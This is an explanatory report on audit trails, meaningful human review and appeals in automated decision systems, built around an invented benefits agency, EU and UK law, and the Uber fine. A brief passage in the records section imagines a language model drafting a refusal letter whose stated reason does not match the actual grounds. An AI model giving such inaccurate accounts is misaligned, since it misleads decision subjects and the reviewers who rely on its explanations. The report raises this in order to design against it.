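# Audit trails and appeals in automated decision systems with human review

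## How a decision passes from software to a reviewer to an appeal

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Lenders use such systems to approve or decline loans, employers to screen applicants, and public agencies to grant or refuse benefits. The organisation that uses the software is the deployer (data protection law usually calls it the "controller"), and the person the decision is about is the decision subject. The software makes mistakes, so many deployers involve people in the process. A reviewer checks a case and has the authority to change its outcome. An appeal lets the decision subject ask for the decision to be reconsidered. Reviews and appeals don't work well without an audit trail, which is the linked, time-ordered set of records of decisions, reviews, appeals and system changes that lets someone later establish what happened.

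Software rarely makes the whole decision. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) draws on field research into migration and asylum in Europe and finds that automated systems mostly assist officials or take over parts of a decision, without replacing people entirely. A wrong outcome can therefore originate at several points, and whoever has to correct it needs to know which.

### An invented benefits agency

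Imagine a benefits agency that decides 10,000 claims a month. The agency is invented and its figures are illustrative.

| Software's output (illustrative) | Claims a month | Share wrong | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| Refuse | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7% | 700 |

A review takes 12 minutes and costs €8. One reviewer completes 30 a day in six hours of reviewing, or 600 in a month of 20 working days. The agency would need four reviewers (3.3, rounded up) and €16,000 a month to review every refusal, or 17 reviewers and €80,000 a month to review every claim.

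No real agency knows the last two columns of that table. It sees 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals and has to estimate the errors among them. One way is to take a random audit sample, which means choosing cases by chance, whatever the system's score, and re-examining them carefully. Complaints can't replace this estimate because people with a wrong approval have little reason to complain. Even if every wrongly refused claimant appealed and won, the agency would correct only 300 of its 700 errors.

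### One refused claim

In one of the 300 wrong refusals, the claimant works part-time for €900 a month and enters that figure on the form. In October her employer also paid her €750 for unused leave, so the tax authority's file shows €1,650 for the month. The agency's programmers set the software to use the tax figure whenever the two differ.

A model then turns her data into a score, an estimated probability that she qualifies. With €1,650 in the income field, the score is 0.31; with €900, it would have been 0.78. A rule turns the score into an outcome, with approval at 0.50 or above and refusal below that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The 0.31 is a prediction. "Refuse" is a recommendation as long as an official still has to act on it, and a decision if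 nobody does. Execution is the stop on her payment. The model may be working exactly as its developers intended; the fault is in the data it received.

In other cases, the rule itself is wrong. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes Colorado's benefits system, whose code imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal and state law allowed no such limits, so the outcome could be wrong even if a patient's data was correct. The system also kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, which Citron says made it impossible to review the basis of its decisions. She proposed that such systems record the actual rule behind every "mini-decision", along with the facts and the identity of whoever entered them. For the part-time worker, such a decision record (the stored data from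 which someone can reconstruct one decision) would hold the €1,650, its source and date, the model version, the 0.31 and the 0.50.

The routing rule then determines whether software alone decides the case or a reviewer sees it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a similar case as an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises that a welfare system should flag claims where income records conflict with declared income, alert a person and, when necessary, hand over the case. The EDPS also warns against assuming that this will happen automatically, because software can register high uncertainty and carry on unless someone has built in a way for it to stop.

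The way a case is routed affects its outcome. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officers examined the application. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but promised in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, to stop using it. As Palmiotto points out, governments often defend their systems by saying that the software does not make the final decision. That defence is weak if the software determines how hard an official looks for reasons to refuse. An audit trail should therefore record why each case was routed as it was.

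The agency's routing rule for conflicting incomes sends the claim to a reviewer, who sees incomes of €900 and €1,650, a score of 0.31 and the word "refuse". The reviewer could override the output, which means making a different decision, but assumes the claimant left something off the form and confirms the refusal. The missing payslip contributed to this decision, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, may have too.

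EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real power to override, and intentions that fit the role. The agency's reviewer lacked the information. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and also compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported, the problem was intentions. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed notices through without proper review. In Poland's job centres, the problem was the power to override. Advisers could formally change the category an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

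The claimant now gets a notice. If it contains only "income too high", she has to guess what went wrong, but if it gives the figure of €1,650 and names the October tax file as its source, she can quickly find the error. A poor decision record first hurts the decision subject at this stage, because an agency cannot send reasons it never stored. Citron argues that inadequate notice discourages some people from seeking a hearing and lowers the value of the hearings that do take place. People also drop out for simpler reasons. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal; some did not know how, and some expected no reply.

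Suppose she appeals and attaches the payslip, and another reviewer reopens the case. Citron worried that hearing officers presume the computer to be right, and proposed training them about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail any reliance on the system's findings. To justify the refusal under the second proposal, the appeal reviewer would have to write that it depends on a monthly income of €1,650, even though the payslip divides that sum into €900 of wages and €750 of leave pay. The reviewer therefore overturns the refusal.

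After a successful appeal, an agency has two corrections to make, and it can easily make one and forget the other. The first is to pay the claimant what it owes her and undo any other effects of the refusal. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends keeping records of these effects, because one decision often triggers others. The second is to fix the software, which will keep treating one-off payments as regular income until someone changes it. Citron saw a legal obstacle to this second correction. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit, and finding a flaw in a large computer system is very expensive relative to the benefit of correcting one person's claim. She wanted courts to also count the errors that the same repair could prevent in thousands of other cases.

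### Before the decision, after it, and over the whole system

People thus enter the process at three points, and at each they need different records.

Human involvement is a person's part in a decision before it takes effect. The EDPS considers that oversight may matter most at this stage, because a person can still stop a harmful output before it reaches anyone. That is right in principle, but a reviewer cannot stop an error they cannot see. Whether the reviewer's part counts in law is a separate question. For that, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends considering factors such as the reviewer's authority, competence and independence.

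A reviewer at this stage quickly needs current information about the inputs and their sources, any conflict between them, the score, and why the case was sent for review. The agency needs a record of what the reviewer saw and did, and the reason they gave. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. For example, reviewers may not have compared both income figures even if the manual required it.

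Human intervention is a person's review of an automated decision after the system has made it, at the decision subject's request. The part-time worker's appeal does not quite fit this definition, since a reviewer had already confirmed the refusal. But EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, and the claimant cannot easily tell the two apart.

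The appeal reviewer needs to see the case as it stood when the claim was refused. Between the refusal and the appeal, the tax authority may have corrected its file, and the agency may have retrained the model or moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55. Running the claim again could then give a different answer without explaining the original one. The agency therefore has to keep the inputs, rule and model version used in the original decision, along with the notice it sent. It must also be able to add information the claimant supplies later, and to show who first handled the case so that someone else can hear the appeal.

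Managers, developers, auditors and regulators are responsible for overseeing the system as a whole, and they do part of this work before the first claim arrives. Individual reviews, however good, cannot replace this oversight, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) give two reasons in *Accountable Algorithms*. First, people who check the decisions made about them will not report errors in their favour, such as the agency's 400 wrong approvals. Second, some faults, including discrimination, are visible only across many people. One claimant's file, however complete, cannot establish that the software refuses part-time workers more often than it should.

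Records for this purpose must be comparable from case to case and include the approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. They also start before the system makes any decisions. Cobbe and colleagues divide a system's life into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and would keep records at each stage, including why the deployer wanted the system, what the supplier promised, how developers chose and tested the data, and what later audits found. The records should cover the reviewers too. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that deployers should continuously assess whether human control is effective, because without this check oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off.

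Cobbe and colleagues advise against storing everything and sorting it out later. Doing so requires vast storage, the files are full of personal data that could leak or attract surveillance, and an investigator may find less in too much material than in too little. They ask that information be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will hold the deployer to account. The three uses above have conflicting requirements on these points, since an auditor may need thousands of rows with the names removed, while an appeal reviewer needs one file with the name on it.

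### Where the ideas come from

Citron started from due process, a person's right to notice and a hearing before the state takes something away. She contributed the idea that an audit trail is a condition of that right and should be built into every system, whichever vendor supplies it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) looks back on the benefit systems of that period and likewise attributes the difficulty of challenging them to missing audit trails.

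Kroll and colleagues used methods from computer science to show how a deployer can prove that it consistently applied an announced set of rules to every case. They call this procedural regularity, and argue that designers must plan for the evidence from the start because tools added afterwards are much weaker. They acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make the rules good. The invented agency could satisfy it and still refuse the part-time worker, provided it announced its preference for the tax figure and applied that preference to everyone.

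In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) shifted attention to the person who wants to object. He treated the means to contest a decision as a requirement at each stage of a system's life, and cautioned that the people who intervene may be biased themselves. He uses "human intervention" more broadly than the definition above, to include people's influence on a system during its development.

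Cobbe and colleagues developed the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, where judges generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether they would have reached the same result. Much of a review can therefore go ahead without an explanation of the model's inner workings. English law does not let a decision-maker rely on relevant information that is factually inaccurate, and a reviewer does not need to understand how the model arrived at 0.31 to see that €1,650 was not the claimant's regular income.

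Contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision about them and have it changed, has a less settled meaning. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation and found that most described it as a mechanism used after a decision, such as an appeal. Alfrink and colleagues defined contestable AI more broadly, as AI that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, and drew a framework of five system features and six development practices from the literature. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), nobody had yet validated that framework, and it lacked the guidance and examples that practitioners would need to apply it.

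## Deciding whether the human involvement counts in law

A reviewer confirmed the refusal of the part-time worker's claim before the agency sent it. If that review counts in law, an official made the decision with help from software. Otherwise, the decision was fully automated, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits it unless an exception applies. UK law is more permissive about fully automated decisions, but it would give the claimant rights to information, to a human review and to contest the outcome.

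A deployer therefore has to check whether a decision is about a person, whether it significantly affects that person, and whether someone with authority, competence, information and time considered the case before the decision took effect. If the decision meets the first two conditions but had no such review, it is "solely automated" and the special rules apply.

### The test applied to a benefit claim

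The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), works through a similar test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM is automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU.

The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion reached after some analysis that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. Software that only applies a simple rule set by a person does not make a decision in this sense. The ICO's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A lettings platform does make a decision when it weighs a tenant's payment history and landlords' ratings, then blocks the lease. The agency's system also makes one when its model scores the part-time worker at 0.31 and the software refuses her. Under the draft's wording,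 a system that only applied a hard-coded income limit, like the one in Colorado's Medicaid software, might fall outside the rules, although a wrong limit can do as much harm as a wrong score.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. The ICO includes both approving and refusing a benefit, so if the invented agency reviews only its 2,000 monthly refusals, it still leaves 8,000 significant decisions to software. Other decisions, such as automatically refusing online credit, qualify because their effect is similarly significant, but film recommendations usually don't. If the same type of decision affects some people much more than others, the ICO wants safeguards for everyone unless the deployer can reliably tell the two groups apart.

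For human involvement to be "meaningful", the ICO lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

Reviewers can't meet the last criterion without enough time, although time is not on the list. Suppose the agency asks four reviewers to handle all 10,000 claims. Together they have 480 hours a month, or just under three minutes a claim instead of 12 (illustrative figures). That is enough time to read the score and the word "refuse", but probably not to compare the form with the tax file.

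The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person, so spot checks don't suffice. If the agency checks a random 200 of its 2,000 refusals, it spends €1,600 instead of the €16,000 it would cost to review them all, but software alone still decides the other 1,800, and about 270 of those decisions are wrong.

The review must also come before the deployer applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats those decisions as automated. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens long before any individual case. The ICO does count the involvement of a human resources manager who reviews a clocking-in system's data and then decides to warn an employee about lateness.

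The agency's reviewer would pass most of this test on paper. The review came in time, the reviewer had authority, and both income figures were on the screen. The weak point is how the reviewer used those figures, because a regulator who saw only deference to the software could treat the refusal as automated. The ICO advises deployers to record how the person was involved, and without that record the agency would struggle to show that the reviewer did more than defer.

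### Uber's automatic suspensions

In the largest case so far about missing human involvement, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for events between 2018 and 2022. Rijo (2026) explains in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud. The systems could also block accounts temporarily for low ratings, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the fraud signals included unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete.

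The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, dates the collective complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator, the AP, led the investigation and CNIL cooperated. The same complaint had already contributed to two other Dutch fines, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

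The AP found that Uber had infringed the GDPR in two ways, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators coordinate. Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had not given drivers the information about them that Article 13 requires. CNIL reports that the AP based the first finding on the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The decisions had a significant effect because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. The AP says Uber has since stopped the violations.

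Uber disputes the facts. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

These replies address different parts of the test. If a person properly reviewed each permanent deactivation beforehand, the AP is wrong about those cases. The chance to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence, because by then the driver has already lost income. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, made the same point about timing when she said a human being should have looked at the decisions first. The argument that suspensions were brief concerns how significant they were, and it may have some merit for a block of an hour. Uber's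 figure of 126 drivers covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the AP has published no total.

The fine also reflects the company's size. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Rijo puts the maximum for Uber at roughly €1.78 billion, so the AP imposed about 46% of it. Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the EDPB noted that there was no final judicial decision, and a court may still reduce or overturn the fine.

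### When the score is the decision

According to the AP, nobody came between Uber's software and the driver, but in credit scoring a second organisation comes between the software and the applicant. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells that score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain its data and correct it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that any decision was the bank's.

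The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The court relied on a finding that, in practice, a low SCHUFA score leads banks to refuse "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

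The court was also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, the case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to consider whether German law provided a valid exception.

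If the benefits agency bought its scores from a supplier and refused almost everyone below 0.50, the supplier could be making automated decisions under EU law even if an official signed every refusal. The agency would still have to establish separately whether its own officials were meaningfully involved. The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so it is open to argument whether a score that counts as one factor among several meets that test.

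### The same threshold, with different consequences in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so people don't have to object first. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a contract could justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

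Britain had the same article until 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The main change is to the rules that apply once a decision counts as solely automated. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that the change is not retroactive.

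Under Article 22C, the deployer must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A platform in Britain could now suspend drivers automatically, as the AP says Uber did, if it had an ordinary legal basis for using their data and provided these four safeguards. In the EU, the same platform would first need an exception.

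Two restrictions remain. A deployer can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance, as its basis for a solely automated decision. If the decision uses special category data, such as health or ethnic origin, the deployer also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The invented agency may therefore be able to automate a housing claim much more easily than a disability claim that includes medical evidence.

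Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define particular arrangements as meaningful involvement or exclude them. They could use this power to tighten or loosen the threshold. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* already sets a lower threshold for the intelligence services. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

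The UK guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and its publication plan, the ICO's *Technology* page, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) report still called the guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November. The Information Commission had replaced the ICO on 30 September, and DCMS's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), confirms that the regulator's role and powers are unchanged. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the guidance will inform, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until the final text appears, a UK deployer can reasonably design its reviews around the five draft criteria, but should expect the details to change.

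### The AI Act applies even if a person decides

Adding a real reviewer takes a decision outside the special rules of Article 22, but it doesn't remove duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties depend on what the system is for, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding eligibility for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, recruiting staff and managing workers. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only preparatory or narrow procedural work, unless it profiles people.

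Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs, which the next section covers.

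The two laws therefore set different tests for the benefits agency's human review. The test under data protection law is whether the reviewer really considered the part-time worker's claim. Under the AI Act, it is whether the software let the reviewer do so and whether the agency chose, trained and supported a suitable person. An agency could comply with the AI Act even if its reviewer did not really consider this claim.

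The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 22 applies in the meantime, so the delay is no reason for a deployer to leave significant decisions to software alone.

### California and Colorado

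California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which its privacy regulator adopted in 2025, resemble the European threshold. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They bind businesses, so they would not cover a California benefits agency.

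From 1 January 2027, a business that uses such technology for these decisions must give notice beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and generally let people opt out. In many cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. A lender could keep making decisions automatically and have people review appeals, much as a UK lender can.

Colorado's 2024 act took a broader approach. It covered AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, so a system could qualify even if an official made the final decision. Deployers would have had to assess the system's impact, give reasons for adverse decisions, let people correct their data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal with human review. Legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating whether to replace the act. The 2024 text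 is therefore an unreliable guide to deployers' duties in December 2026, and anyone operating in Colorado should check the current statute.

### Does the test reward nominal review?

Critics say the threshold creates a perverse incentive. Suppose the invented agency is in Britain and can work in one of two ways. In the first, it automates its refusals, gives full reasons and has a trained reviewer reopen any case on request. It then owes its claimants all four safeguards. In the second, it gives four reviewers three minutes a claim and tells them to keep up. It will then say that a person made every decision and that it owes claimants none of the safeguards, although other data protection duties still apply. A deployer that wants the fewest obligations has a reason to choose the second arrangement, even though its claimants may well be worse off.

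Regulators say that a nominal reviewer doesn't count. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes early advice that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports the same view in the 2026 draft, under which involvement must be active and not tokenistic. If the regulator examined the reviews that the second agency's staff signed, it could classify the refusals as automated, and the agency would then be in breach for every claimant it had denied the safeguards.

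In principle this answers the objection, but it depends on somebody checking, and a considered confirmation and a careless one can leave the same tick in the file. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who use automation in recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. EU regulators plan action on recruitment for 2027.

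An obvious check for a regulator is how often reviewers agree with the software, but the regulator also needs an independent estimate of the software's error rate to interpret the result. In the invented agency, 15% of refusals are wrong, so perfect reviewers would confirm 85% of them. If the agency's reviewers confirm 99%, they change only 20 of 2,000 refusals and correct at most 20 of the 300 errors. If only 1% of the software's refusals were wrong, the same 99% could reflect excellent work.

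Another remedy is to give people the same rights whether or not a person took part in the decision. In *Briefing*, a paper for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, Delli Santi (2025) urged Parliament to extend the Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions, but Parliament kept the existing threshold. The proposal would bring many more decisions under the safeguards and cost deployers more, but it would remove the legal advantage of hiring someone merely to approve the system's decisions. An agency can adopt it voluntarily by giving every refused claimant reasons and a human review on request. The agency then doesn't have to prove that each earlier review was meaningful before it hears an appeal.

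### Duties by regime

| Regime | What triggers it | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Don't make the decision unless contract, law or explicit consent allows it; then protect the person, usually with human intervention and a way to contest | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same kind of decision, without meaningful human involvement | Provide information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest; meet extra conditions for special category data | In force since 5 February 2026; detailed guidance in draft |
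| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use, even if a person decides | Provider: design for effective oversight. Deployer: assign competent people with authority and support, monitor, keep logs, inform people | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A business replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Give notice, explain on request, offer an opt-out or in many cases a human appeal | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
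| Colorado's act, as passed in 2024 | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Assess impact, give reasons, allow correction, offer an appeal with human review where feasible | Start postponed to 30 June 2026; check the current statute |

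## What to record about each decision

If a regulator doubts that the agency's reviewer really considered the part-time worker's claim, the agency has to answer from the records it kept at the time. Her appeal reviewer and the programmers who later repair the software depend on the same records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems, proposes testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, output and any human intervention. This test suits a benefits agency just as well.

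To pass that test, an agency can list the questions people will ask about a decision months later, and store what it needs to answer each one. The table shows these questions and the records needed to answer them for the refusal. Its dates, names and version numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Fields to store | Entry for the part-time worker |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system know? | Each input's value, source and time of arrival; conflicts; missing documents | Declared income €900, claim form, 2 November 2026. Tax file income €1,650, arrived 5 November. Conflict: yes. Payslip: none |
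| Which version and rules did it apply? | Model version; version and owner of each rule and threshold | Model 4.2. Income rule 7: "if the figures differ, use the tax file". Approval threshold 0.50, policy version 12, owner: head of claims |
| What did it produce? | Score, recommendation, time | 0.31, "refuse", 12 November, 09:14 |
| Why did the case take its route? | Routing rule version and the condition that triggered it | Routing rule 3: income sources conflict, send to a reviewer |
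| What did the reviewer see and do? | Identity and authority; copy of what was on the screen; start and end times; action; reason | Reviewer R-17, may approve or refuse. Saw both incomes, the score and "refuse". 10:02 to 10:06. Confirmed. Reason: "Income too high" |
| What did the agency tell the claimant? | Exact notice, date, channel, appeal instructions | Letter of 13 November: October income was €1,650 according to the tax authority; appeal within 30 days |
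| What happened later? | Appeals, new evidence, new outcome, payments, changes to the system | 25 November: appeal with payslip (€900 wages, €750 leave pay). 3 December: reviewer R-08 approves. 4 December: agency pays. Repair of income rule 7: requested, still open |

The first row holds a copy of the €1,650 figure because a link to the tax file would show a different number once the tax authority corrected it. The arrival time helps show where an error occurred. If the payslip had reached the agency on 10 November and nobody had attached it to the claim, the fault would lie with the agency's post room, not its income rule.

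Rules and thresholds need their own version numbers. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) keeps the threshold policy outside the model so that an operator can change either one without changing the other. If the agency lowered its threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, the part-time worker's score of 0.31 would lead to an approval, but the model would still be version 4.2. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) apply the same idea to the threshold that sets how closely a person examines a case. They want it to have a named owner and a copy stored with every record it affects.

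*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the specific policy clauses behind each decision, so that whoever wrote the policy can trace a contested outcome to the clause responsible. If the record cites "Income rule 7" rather than "Eligibility policy", the agency's programmers can go straight to one line of code instead of searching a manual.

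The last row grows over time. Akhtar and Freeman require a history that people can add to but not rewrite, and in their design an argument that a reviewer rejects stops counting towards the result but stays on file. The agency should likewise record the approval of 3 December below the refusal of 12 November without replacing it. Making later changes detectable is a separate technical problem. Akhtar and Freeman also want the whole history to be retrievable in one query, so the agency needs to use the same claim number in the scoring software, review screen, letter system and payment system.

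### Logs, explanations and grounds

The agency probably already has a technical log. Its entries for 12 November might show that the software queried the tax file at 09:14:06, that the reply took 80 milliseconds and that the model returned a result a second later. Those entries help if the software crashed or the tax authority's server failed to answer, but they track events in a machine rather than what happened to a person, which is what a decision record tracks. One refusal may leave traces in the logs of five systems without any of them showing why the software used €1,650 instead of €900.

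Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about human approvals in *Guarded Commits*. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved or which policy was in force. Their design stores a fixed copy of the evidence shown to the reviewer, along with the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version, the times, and the version of the software that displayed it. The software that carries out the action first checks for a valid approval of that exact item, and does not proceed without one. In the agency, the payment system would stop a payment only if it found a matching review. If someone edited the claim after the review, the old approval would no longer match.

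The team tried the idea on 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. Where the data contained digital fingerprints of the reviewed items, replaying the records reproduced them. This shows that the records are feasible to build, but the team did not compare the design with an approval process in real use. They also acknowledge that nobody can replay evidence that reached the reviewer outside the screen. If R-17 had telephoned the employer, the call would be in the record only if R-17 had written it down.

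An explanation needs the same caution as a bare approval because it can differ from the grounds of the decision. The grounds are the inputs and rules that determined the decision, and an explanation is an account of them that a person or program writes. The software refused the part-time worker because income rule 7 selected €1,650 and the resulting score fell below 0.50. Suppose the agency has a language model draft its letters, and hers reads "You did not provide enough evidence of your income." That would survive a quick check because the file contains no payslip, but nobody asked her for one. If the agency stored only the letter, an appeal reviewer would look for missing evidence and might never examine the rule.

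Ren and colleagues treat an AI system's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". They rank evidence as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest: the system's own account, internal records, rerunning or stress-testing the decision, inspecting the model, and confirmation from an outside party. In their invented example, a trading system's books show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The benefits agency's equivalent of the broker's statement is the payslip, which came from the employer and corrected what the agency's file implied.

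The ranking is also useful for assessing reviewers' reasons. Reviewer R-17 wrote "Income too high", and the copy of the screen and the times help someone test that reason. The review took four minutes instead of the usual 12, which may be a reason to ask questions, although a fast reviewer isn't necessarily careless.

An agency can reduce the gap between its explanation of a decision and the actual grounds by producing the explanation from those grounds. In Akhtar and Freeman's design, a scoring engine selects the outcome from stored arguments, and a separate component explains the outcome but cannot choose it. An auditor can recompute the outcome from those arguments without rerunning a language model. Ren and colleagues similarly require every statement in a readable account to cite the record it rests on. The false sentence about missing evidence would have failed that rule, because the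 drafter had no request for evidence to cite.

### Reconstructing the refusal

Suppose a court asks in 2027 why the agency refused the claim. An auditor takes the stored inputs and applies income rule 7, which selects €1,650. The auditor then runs model 4.2, compares the score with 0.50 and applies routing rule 3. If the score is again 0.31 and the case again goes to a reviewer, the record accounts for the refusal. If the score is 0.44, the record is missing something, perhaps an input that nobody stored or a change in the code that prepares the data.

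This works only if the agency has kept the old model, rules and preparation code. It needs one copy of each version, not one per claim, so this takes little storage. It is harder if a supplier runs the model on its own servers. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update such models, so the version an organisation tested may not be the one in use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a provider can do this without changing the model's name, and describes a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI supplies with its outputs to help customers notice changes. The agency should store that fingerprint, but it cannot rebuild a retired model from it, so it would also need a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions available.

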